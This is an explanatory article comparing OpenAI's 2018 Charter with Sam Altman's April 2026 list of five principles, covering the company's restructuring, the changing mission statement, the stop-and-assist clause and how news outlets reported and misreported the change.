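# Press and expert reactions to OpenAI's April 2026 principles

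## The 2018 Charter and the April 2026 principles

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing that mission. On 26 April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) names five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

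Most news outlets compared the April 2026 post with the 2018 Charter, and much of the argument since has been about what OpenAI added, what it left out and whether the old promises still hold. OpenAI itself had changed since 2018, when it was a laboratory that published most of its research. By late 2025 it was a business worth about half a trillion dollars and had just taken a new legal form.

### The Charter

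The Charter is about 430 words long. It opens by stating OpenAI's mission and defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test that doesn't depend on how a system works internally.

OpenAI then adds that it will try to build AGI itself, but will also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the same result. Because its mission is for AGI to turn out well, rather than to build AGI itself, OpenAI can succeed by helping a rival that gets there first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog coalition that includes lawyers and policy advocates, complains that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, which blurs this distinction.

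The rest of the Charter is organised under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use whatever influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put another party's interests first, as a trustee must do for the beneficiaries of a trust. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. The word "primary" leaves room for OpenAI to have other, secondary duties. OpenAI also says that it will need a lot of money, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

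"Long-term safety" contains the Charter's most disputed passage. OpenAI commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to press for its adoption across the field. It worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is known as the stop-and-assist clause, or to some writers "merge and assist". The reasoning is that two developers who are nearly tied each have a motive to skip tests, because a month of caution could lose them the lead. If one drops out and helps the other, much of that motive goes away.

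The Charter defines the trigger for this promise much more loosely than the promise itself. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and it gives only an example of a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a careful rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI was further behind, that condition would be met and OpenAI would owe the rival its help. But the Charter does not specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether the rival is careful enough, and it does not define "value-aligned". Presumably OpenAI would make these judgements itself, even though triggering the clause would go against its commercial interest. Safety commentators still argue over what the clause requires.

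Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to shape AGI's effect on society. This is in tension with the section on safety, since a laboratory that insists on being at the front adds another competitor to the race OpenAI fears. The stop-and-assist clause reconciles the two, at least in theory, by committing OpenAI to stop competing and help if a trustworthy project is about to build AGI first.

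Under the Charter's last heading, "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI commits to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods that help society on the way to AGI. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, and to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

### The restructuring

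According to *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help expand its research and deployment, and kept control of the subsidiary. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that $6.6 billion of new investment in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional business with no cap on shareholders' profits.

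OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and proposed one that kept the nonprofit in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two attorneys general with prompting this change. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

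The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns part of it. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors 47 per cent. In the announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, the chair of OpenAI's board valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025), which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

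The Foundation's stake has grown since. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the equity stake at close to $200 billion.

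The Foundation's 26 per cent stake determines its share of any gain in the company's value, but its control comes from a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and can remove them, as long as it holds that stock. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but appoints no directors. Gioino's statement that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" confuses equity with control. Others own 74 per cent of the equity, but the Foundation kept the power to choose the board.

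The Foundation may not use that power independently, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also serve on the corporation's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. The overlap is a fair objection, because a director on both boards who thinks the company is putting revenue before the mission would have to overrule, as a member of the Foundation's board, a decision that he or she had probably supported on the corporation's board.

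The attorneys general obtained some protection against this for safety. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

They also wrote the Charter into the deal, a fact that many comparisons of the two texts omit. The Delaware Department of Justice lists a commitment by OpenAI that the public benefit corporation (PBC) will use the Charter's principles to execute the mission. California's version is narrower, saying that the corporation "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". So six months before Altman's post, OpenAI had told two state governments that the Charter was its working statement of principles.

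It is less clear how much this binds the company. The memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of corporate action, including any change to the mission in the certificate of incorporation. It also requires 21 days' notice to California's attorney general for a separate list of events, which also covers the mission. Neither list includes an edit to the OpenAI Charter. (The "Delaware charter" that the memorandum protects is the certificate of incorporation, a different document.) On a strict reading, California can insist that the Charter stay public, but would have a harder time insisting that OpenAI carry out a given sentence in it.

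### How the mission statement lost the word "safely"

American nonprofits must briefly describe their mission on their yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026), a post by a software developer, collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and traces each edit.

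The 2016 version described OpenAI's goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and helping the world build safe AI. In 2018 OpenAI cut a sentence about openly sharing its plans. In 2021 it changed the goal of helping the world build safe AI technology to developing and deploying the technology itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making the mission to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity". The 2023 text was the same. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the text to one sentence, which gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The cut removed the reference to safety and the phrase about financial return.

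The word "safely" appeared only in 2022 and 2023, according to Willison's record and the filing texts printed in Gioino's *Fortune* article, although Gioino writes that it had been in every filing before 2024. All of those filings did mention "safe" AI technology in some way, and the article's larger point, that the 2024 wording has no safety language at all, is right.

But apart from the definition of AGI in the middle, the surviving sentence was already the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter. In the Charter, the next sentence is about building "safe and beneficial AGI", and one of the four headings is about safety. In effect, OpenAI used the Charter's opening line in its tax return and omitted the rest. Gioino quotes the company's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

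Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed that OpenAI's mission no longer mentions safety, takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The edit alone is not enough to show this, since the Charter stayed up and the restructuring added new safety rules. Ebrahim makes a narrower and stronger argument that people will find it hard to hold either board to account for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the corporation's mentions it. This is more pressing because directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety.

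### The five principles

Altman's post is longer than the Charter, at a little over 1,000 words, and much looser in style. It begins with a choice between two futures. Power could lie with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people across most fields, or people could hold it in a decentralised way. Altman thinks decentralisation is much better and says OpenAI's goal is to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The post then restates the mission and lists the principles.

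The democratization principle commits OpenAI to resist the potential of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". It calls for everyone to have access to AI, and for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, not by AI laboratories alone. Governments and voters would have to make those decisions, which is a lot to ask of them. Altman names no process, no decision that OpenAI would hand over and no date, so in a year's time there would be little to check to see whether the company had kept this promise.

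Under the Empowerment principle, OpenAI should build products that let people reliably do increasingly valuable tasks, and should give users as much autonomy as it reasonably can while limiting harm. Altman distinguishes catastrophic harm from "local harms" and from corrosive effects on society. OpenAI should err on the side of caution where the effects are uncertain and relax the constraints as evidence comes in, but Altman does not discuss what happens if the evidence is bad. Of the principles, this one depends most on OpenAI's own conduct rather than anyone else's.

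Under the principle of universal prosperity, Altman describes a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. He expects wide access to AI with plenty of computing power to bring this about, above all through scientific discovery. For that to happen, he says, governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone shares in the value AI creates, and "we" need to build enormous amounts of infrastructure and bring down its cost. He uses the principle to explain why OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and pushing for data centres all over the world. This leaves OpenAI to build the infrastructure and governments to decide how the gains are shared. Altman does not say which economic models governments should consider, and does not offer a share of OpenAI's own revenue under this heading.

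Resilience is the longest of the five principles and the one that covers safety. Its premise is that no AI laboratory can secure a good future alone. Altman gives two examples. Very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and society would then need defences that work against any pathogen. Models are also getting better at breaking into computer systems, so defenders should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI promises to work on such risks with companies, governments and others, and to make "significant use of our Foundation's resources". This fits the initial commitment of $25 billion to health and technical work on AI resilience that Taylor had already described for the Foundation. The word "our" is a little odd, though, because the Foundation legally controls the company, and here the company's chief executive, who also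 sits on the Foundation's board, is promising the Foundation's money.

Altman calls this an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages so that the company and society can learn from each one. The argument for this practice is that institutions adapt only to what they have encountered, and that adapting takes time. An obvious objection is that it makes the public part of the test, and some mistakes are hard to reverse. Altman partly anticipates this objection by adding that, besides releasing systems in stages, OpenAI must make them safe and continue its work on technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

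The adaptability principle covers changes to the other four. OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". In the post's example, OpenAI could at some point have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, presumably by restricting what users can do to reduce a danger. Altman cites GPT-2 as a reason for flexibility. OpenAI hesitated to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of this early language model. He now calls that "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

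### The two texts side by side

| Topic | The Charter (2018) | The principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Defined, and present under all four headings | No definition; appears in the mission sentence and once more |
| Competition | OpenAI fears a late race and will stop competing with, and assist, a careful project that is close to AGI | No promise to stop competing; Altman expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" |
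| Safety | OpenAI will do the research that makes AGI safe and spread it across the field | Technical alignment, staged release and defences across society; caution first, fewer limits as evidence comes in |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power, through wide access and democratic decisions |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No fiduciary duty; a "responsibility" to minimise harm, and an acceptance of public scrutiny |
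| Right to change course | No amendment clause; OpenAI expects to publish less of its research | Altman expects positions to change and promises to explain when, how and why |

Altman's post has no equivalent of the Charter's sentence on duty, but the restructuring agreements have something like it. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to "the public beneficiaries". In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". So the Foundation's directors owe a duty of roughly this kind regardless of Altman's post. Most of them also serve as directors of the corporation, where they must weigh its shareholders' returns as well, except on safety and security.

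Several news reports summed up the difference between the texts by counting uses of "AGI", which appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in the post. The count is correct. The Charter uses the abbreviation three times in the introduction, twice under "Broadly distributed benefits", three times under "Long-term safety", and twice each under "Technical leadership" and "Cooperative orientation". It also uses the full phrase "artificial general intelligence" once, just before the abbreviation. The post uses "AGI" once in the sentence that states the mission and once in the phrase "other AGI efforts".

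Raw counts of "AGI" understate the drop in its use, because the post is about two and a half times as long as the Charter. The term makes up roughly one word in 36 of the Charter and one in more than 500 of the post. It is less clear what this shows, because the mission is still about AGI and Altman also writes of "truly general AI" and "superintelligence", which the count misses. AGI is still a subject of the post, but the post isn't organised around it as the Charter was. OpenAI wrote the Charter about the future arrival of AGI and how to behave as it approached, whereas Altman writes mostly about products that people already use and the risks they bring.

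The use of "commit" or "committed" may be more informative. The Charter uses these words five times, each time for something OpenAI undertakes to do. The post uses them once, near the end, where OpenAI is committed to "doing our part to make the future better than the past", a commitment that would be hard to break. Altman also uses "we will" to promise that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power, work with others on new risks, use the Foundation's resources and be transparent about changes. The last promise is quite specific, but none has a trigger condition, even one as loose as the Charter's two-year condition.

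OpenAI's opposition to concentrated power was already in the 2018 Charter, under its first heading, though a quick comparison can make it look new in 2026. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that concentrate power. The 2026 principles instead warn of a few companies controlling superintelligence, a group that might well include OpenAI, and propose spreading the technology widely. Readers who think wide distribution is the best protection will find the new version more ambitious, while those who worry about OpenAI's own size will notice that a limit on its conduct has become a general aim.

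OpenAI's description of competition has also changed. The Charter treats it as a source of danger because a race leaves no time for precautions. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes the commercial case that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Both views can be true, but they support different decisions when a company is considering whether to stand aside for a rival.

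The new text still mentions cooperation with rivals, contrary to the belief that this has vanished. Near the end of the section on resilience, Altman writes that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to make sure that they have sufficiently solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". The passage is only one sentence long and contains the post's second use of "AGI".

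Altman's sentence is weaker than the Charter's stop-and-assist clause in some ways and broader in others. It is a forecast ("we expect there will be periods") rather than a commitment, it does not require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone, and it has no trigger. But it includes governments, which the Charter's clause does not, and it covers "societal problems" as well as technical ones. Under the Charter, OpenAI would help the leading project finish, so AGI might arrive just as soon but with less of a race, whereas Altman's sentence suggests that the work itself might wait. If OpenAI and its competitors did hold off until they had solved the alignment problem, that would be a larger step than anything in the Charter, but the sentence gives no assurance that they will.

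### Whether the post replaces the Charter

Altman does not mention the Charter in the post or claim to replace it. He calls the five items "the principles that guide our work". OpenAI opened the Charter by describing it as the principles the company uses to carry out its mission, and wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI. Taken literally, the two documents give OpenAI two current sets of principles, and the company has not published a rule for what happens when they conflict.

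The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause in place. Its text matches AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *OpenAI Charter*, word for word. Not For Private Gain found the Charter on the website in September and marked OpenAI as compliant with the duty to publish it. But the company had begun, at least in public, to treat the April 2026 principles as the operative ones. In a policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's post.

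The adaptability principle promises transparency, but Altman's post does not explain how or why the five principles changed the Charter's commitments, if they did. The documents better support the reading that they changed nothing, since the Charter remains public and the restructuring agreements refer to it by name. In that case, the fiduciary duty to humanity and the stop-and-assist clause are still in force, and OpenAI could confirm that in a sentence. Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the stop-and-assist clause. It asked the company to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it still holds to the commitment and to describe what it has done to prepare for carrying it out.

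## How news outlets first reported the principles

Altman published the post on a Sunday and did not mention the Charter in it, so journalists had to compare the two themselves, which they began doing within a day. Business Insider, an American business news site, published the most widely repeated comparison, and outlets from Korea to the Arab world reused its figures and framing.

### Business Insider's three changes

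Business Insider ran a headline about what had changed "since the original version, 6 years ago". AllMind, a site for investors, reused the headline for its own summary, *OpenAI just updated its principles. Here's what changed since the original version*. The website index.vn carries what appears to be the full Business Insider article, without credit. Outlets that do credit Business Insider describe the same three changes: less emphasis on AGI, a turn towards competition, and vaguer commitments.

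Business Insider correctly counted 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 document and two in the new one, and concluded that OpenAI was now interested in AI "across the board". It illustrated the new emphasis with Altman's line that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". AGI would presumably be one of those levels, so the line doesn't really show OpenAI focusing less on AGI.

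OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provides firmer evidence. It included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced the clause's history in a blog post of 27 April, the day it appeared to end, and turned to the Charter for a definition of AGI. The clause had given both companies a financial reason to care whether a system counted as AGI, so its end made the label matter less to OpenAI's business, whatever words Altman chose.

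Business Insider called the change on competition a "180-degree shift", contrasting the Charter's stop-and-assist clause with a new document that doesn't mention stepping aside or sharing progress. Business Insider was right to report the missing clause, which is probably the most important difference between the texts, but "180-degree" is too strong. OpenAI never promised to avoid competition in general, and Business Insider itself quotes the Charter's line that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The article also leaves out Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further.

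Business Insider went further, writing that OpenAI's new document implicitly commits the company, if needed, to "prioritize being competitive over AI for everyone". It supported this with two sentences from the adaptability principle. In one, Altman acknowledges that OpenAI is "a much larger force in the world" than it was and promises to be transparent about changes to its principles. In the other, he imagines periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

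Both sentences are about users' freedom (empowerment) and society's defences against the dangers of AI (resilience), not about competitors. Suppose OpenAI had a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It could release the model to everyone at once, or only to the people who maintain important software for the first few months, so that they could repair the flaws before criminals found them. The restricted release would trade some empowerment for more resilience.

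Business Insider was right that such a trade would give some people less access to AI, but OpenAI would be making it for safety and would probably lose sales. A company that cared mostly about beating its rivals would be tempted to release the model widely before anyone had prepared. The Business Insider article mentions a likely example of the trade Altman describes, a "highly capable and tightly controlled" model called Mythos from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers.

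Altman gives no test for the trade-off, so a reader could reasonably worry that OpenAI would decide for itself what resilience requires, and might use it as an excuse to keep its best systems for favoured customers. But that is a prediction about how OpenAI might abuse the sentence, and Business Insider presented its conclusion as something the document already implied. The missing stop-and-assist clause is much better evidence that OpenAI has become more willing to compete.

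The last of the three changes Business Insider identified was that "commitments got vaguer". It said OpenAI built the Charter around the phrases "we will", "we commit" and "we expect", and now offers suggestions to the whole technology industry instead of setting goals for itself. The conclusion is mostly right, but two of the three phrases do not support it. "We will" appears three times in the Charter and six times in the post, a similar rate given the post's greater length. "We expect" appears once in each, and only the language of commitment has become rarer.

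Altman uses the phrase "we need" seven times in the post, counting one "we also need", while the Charter doesn't use it. Sometimes "we" is clearly OpenAI, as in "we need to build products that enable this". At other times it could be OpenAI, the industry or everyone, as when Altman writes that "we need to ensure" that democratic processes settle key decisions about AI. A company is hard to hold to a need that it may share with everyone else. This is probably why Business Insider got the impression that OpenAI had addressed the document to other people.

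### How the reading spread

Digital Today, a Korean news site, credits Business Insider and repeats the count of 12 and two. It condenses the same comparison into a move away from AGI and towards "competitiveness, AI infrastructure and the broader technology ecosystem". An Arabic report, Jawlah's *Fundamental changes to OpenAI’s principles after 8 years*, also credits Business Insider and covers AGI, competition and the wording of commitments. It repeats the original's aside that many people see AGI as a distant goal.

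Some writers used Business Insider's article without making that clear. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), a blog post of 27 April, states that the 2026 version talks about "AI across the board", and puts the phrase in quotation marks. Altman never uses that phrase. Business Insider used it to describe his post, so the blogger was apparently quoting the news report and mistaking its words for OpenAI's.

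As the count of AGI mentions spread, some outlets also drew larger conclusions from it. *Their principles*, a newsletter article, opens with the count and argues that AGI was the whole reason OpenAI existed and that the company has now "downgraded" it to a footnote. *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*, from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, takes the two mentions as a sign of "a wider commitment to AI infrastructure". A word count can't support either conclusion. Altman still gives AGI as the subject of OpenAI's mission, and he discusses infrastructure under one of the five principles.

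The figure was probably popular because it is short, anyone can check it in a minute, and it seems to prove something that many people already suspected about OpenAI. Most of these reports seem to go back to a single count, but a reader who saw the figure in several languages could easily think that several journalists had found it independently.

Business Insider also discussed Anthropic's rise alongside OpenAI's change of tone. It reported that investor demand had pushed Anthropic's value to around $1 trillion on secondary markets, where people trade shares a company has already issued, compared with a figure in the mid-$800 billions for OpenAI. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* cited this reporting and presented Anthropic's rise as a cause of the change, calling the loss of the stop-and-assist promise "hard to read as anything other than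 a response to the current moment."

This explanation is plausible, since a company gives up more by promising to help a rival when that rival is ahead, but it is a guess. Altman gives no reason for omitting the promise, and neither ChatAI nor Business Insider cites anyone at OpenAI who gives one. The company might have left it out for another reason, perhaps because the Charter already contained it.

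### Euronews and heise

On 27 April, the European broadcaster Euronews published a comparison of OpenAI's new and earlier principles, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). The article said that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than before and was prioritising "a broader rollout of its technology". It also said that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious project and was now making "vague society-wide callouts".

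Desmarais's points closely match Business Insider's three changes and appear in the same order. Both articles quote the same two Charter sentences on fiduciary duty and conflicts of interest, and both discuss the "much larger force" sentence in connection with competition, although Altman placed it under adaptability. Desmarais does not cite Business Insider, and two reporters comparing the same short documents could well notice the same things, but the articles may not be fully independent readings.

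Desmarais adds some material of her own. She quotes Altman's sentence about working with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", which Business Insider left out. Euronews readers therefore get a fairer picture of the commitment to cooperation that remains in the new text. To explain the reduced emphasis on AGI, she cites Altman's personal blog, where he wrote earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring.

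The blog post is evidence against the claim that OpenAI is less concerned with AGI. In it, Altman compares AGI to an object so powerful that people lose their judgement over it, which suggests that he still considers it important. The post better supports the other half of Desmarais's account, the broader rollout. On this reading, Altman wants wide distribution because he still expects AGI to be extremely powerful and does not want a single owner to control it.

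Her complaint about vagueness fits some passages better than others. Altman's hope for "widespread flourishing" doesn't call for any specific action, but the resilience principle contains definite proposals on pathogens and software security. Even there, Altman doesn't say which parts OpenAI would do, or by when.

The German technology publisher heise reads the post more politically in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The article describes OpenAI as "maturing" and finds Altman's tone more personal and conciliatory than the Charter's. In heise's view, the Charter was mainly about safety and the long-term risks of AGI, while OpenAI now describes AI as a tool that is already changing society. The article says this "rhetorically" plays down AGI as the industry's holy grail. As an example of how much the tool can already do, it cites GPT-5.5, which OpenAI promotes as an agent for software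 development, research and data analysis.

According to heise, Altman was answering criticism that OpenAI already faced. This explains the word count better than most of the reports that relied on it. The article connects the universal prosperity principle with questions that QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI over its ties to US politics, had been raising about who gains from automation and what governments should do. It concludes that OpenAI now wants a social and political role as well as a technical one.

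heise is also wary of Altman's stand against concentrated power. It points out that OpenAI is itself one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and suggests that the commitment could be a reaction to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. The article offers no direct evidence of this motive, and it notes that Altman had already spoken in favour of international regulation. Nor was concentrated power a new subject for OpenAI. What heise picks up correctly is the greater prominence of the subject, which Altman raises before he has even stated the mission.

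Graham Barlow, the senior editor for AI at the technology site TechRadar, disliked the flexibility of OpenAI's principles. He found the document contradictory, because safety requires restraint while scale requires speed, and finished it unsure what the company's principles were. It reminded him of the Groucho Marx joke about a man who has other principles if people don't like the first set.

The contradiction is less damaging than Barlow suggests. Principles often conflict, and the Charter's did too, but it gave at least a rough condition for settling the conflict. Altman gives one example of a possible trade-off and promises to explain changes, so Barlow has a point that OpenAI has more discretion than before.

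Two other early articles relied less on the Charter. The Decoder read the principles as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, judged them against the previous month's news about the company.

### Outlets that summarised the post

Several outlets only reported what Altman had written. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog opened its 27 April report, *Altman Outlines Five OpenAI Principles for Achieving ‘Universal AI Benefit’*, with the aim of decentralising power by putting AI in as many hands as possible. It also embedded his announcement on X, which contains only the five principles' names and a link. Shubham (2026) led with the same aim in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*, written for the technology site Tech2, and explained that OpenAI thinks wider access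 is not enough unless more people also have a say in how AI is governed.

On 28 April, Inshorts, an app that condenses news stories into a few lines, published Tiwari (2026), *Altman shares 5 rules that will decide OpenAI's future business decisions*, based on a report in the *Indian Express*. Tiwari briefly explains democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity and resilience, but only names adaptability. This omission is unfortunate because adaptability is the principle under which OpenAI may revise the others. The title also overstates the principles' role, since Altman writes only that they "guide our work".

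The security newsletter OODA Loop took a similar approach in *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*. It called the post OpenAI's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter and mentioned that American and European regulators were tightening their oversight of AI laboratories. OODA Loop presented the principles as a framework for developing AGI, whereas Business Insider reported that OpenAI was shifting its focus away from AGI. The text partly supports both descriptions, since Altman introduces the principles directly after a mission sentence about AGI and then hardly uses the term again.

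These summaries mostly repeated OpenAI's case as Altman had made it. Readers who saw only the headlines at Tech2 or ForkLog would have learned that OpenAI opposes concentrated power or wants AI to benefit everyone, but nothing about the promises in the Charter. Business Insider instead reported that OpenAI had abandoned commitments. The early coverage was therefore not uniformly hostile, although the critical comparison was what other writers went on to develop.

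### Errors in the coverage

Business Insider's "6 years ago" should be eight, since OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, as Willison notes. The text of the article gives the correct year throughout, so the error did its readers little harm, but it helps trace the article's influence. Digital Today's headline also describes the revision as OpenAI's first in six years, as does an anonymous blog post, *From "Benefit Humanity" to "Trade Off Empowerment"* (2026), whose title draws on the sentence that Business Insider misread and adds that "no one is talking about it". Jawlah and ChatAI both cite Business Insider but give the correct figure of eight years, which they presumably worked out themselves.

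Smaller mistakes are common in the other reports.

| Source | What it reported | What the texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Desmarais | AGI stands for "artificial general superintelligence" | The Charter has "artificial general intelligence", which it defines by economically valuable work |
| Desmarais | OpenAI's examples could include using ChatGPT against models that create pathogens | Altman proposes defences that work against any pathogen and does not mention ChatGPT |
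| BeInCrypto | The empowerment principle promises access to AI and to the token markets around it | Altman does not mention tokens |
| BeInCrypto | Altman presented the post as the first major update since 2018 | The post does not mention 2018 or the Charter |
| Jawlah | The Charter mentions AGI more than 12 times | It uses the abbreviation exactly 12 times |
| Digital Today | Altman published the principles on 27 April | The post carries the date 26 April; the time difference with Korea may explain this |
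| OODA Loop | Altman gives each principle one paragraph | Each principle has between two and five paragraphs |
| ForkLog | Altman envisions a world where "prosperity reaches levels that are currently hard to imagine" | Altman wrote of "widespread flourishing"; ForkLog also has a Russian edition, so this may be a retranslation |
| *Their principles* | Iterative deployment is a new organising concept | Altman calls it a "long-held strategy" |

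Two more serious errors concern the kind of document Altman published. His post left OpenAI's mission unchanged, but heise reported in its headline that OpenAI was redefining it. Desmarais calls the post "a new mission statement", then reports a few paragraphs later that both documents contain the mission.

The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the stop-and-assist promise in it, but other writers treated the post as a new version of the Charter from which OpenAI had cut the inconvenient parts. Demystify's title describes the company as rewriting its Charter, BeInCrypto refers to "the 2026 charter", and ChatAI describes the promise as "removed entirely from the 2026 version". *From “Benefit Humanity” to “Trade Off Empowerment”* says that Altman "deleted that promise".

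Altman is partly to blame for this confusion, because a sentence on the Charter's status would have prevented it. OpenAI also benefits undeservedly from the mistake. If it had deleted the promise, critics could only complain about the deletion, but while the Charter remains public, they can still quote it and ask whether OpenAI intends to keep the promise.

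## The charge that the principles justify OpenAI's business

Most early reports compared Altman's post with OpenAI's Charter. *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, published by the AI news site The Decoder on 27 April, instead treats the principles as a rationale for the company's more unusual commercial decisions.

The argument starts with the choice Altman presents between power held by a few companies and power held by people. The Decoder noted that he leaves out a market with many competing providers. Since his stated goal is to get AI to as many people as possible, he seems to judge decentralisation by how many people can use AI rather than by how many companies supply it. By that measure, OpenAI could be the main supplier to everyone in the world and still claim to promote decentralisation.

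Altman does omit competition between suppliers as a protection against concentrated power. He mentions other AI developers only as partners in solving safety problems. He and Brockman made that argument for competition seven months later, when OpenAI published their statement that competition "gives people choice".

There is a case for leaving out competition, The Decoder's third option. Altman's bad outcome is "a small handful of companies", which could compete fiercely while everyone else has little say. To avoid that outcome, competition would have to include many providers, or models that people can run for themselves, and not just OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More competitors might also worsen the race that OpenAI feared in the Charter. That would be a respectable reason not to present competition as the answer, but Altman doesn't give it.

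The Decoder's conclusion follows only in part. Nothing in the post would stop OpenAI from becoming the central supplier. But Altman does not treat access as sufficient, because he asks for democratic decisions about AI "in addition to giving everyone access". A company that accepted such decisions would have less power, however many customers it had. Altman does not say how they would be made, though, whereas OpenAI can provide access on its own and already earns revenue from it.

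### Access and control

People have access to an AI model if they can use it at a price they can afford. Whoever controls the model sets that price, decides what the model will refuse to do, and can change or withdraw it. A small firm that runs its customer service on ChatGPT has access to a powerful model, and may compete better with larger firms as a result. But it has no say in whether OpenAI raises the price or retires the model. Its only real protection is to switch to another supplier, which is why the option The Decoder said was missing matters.

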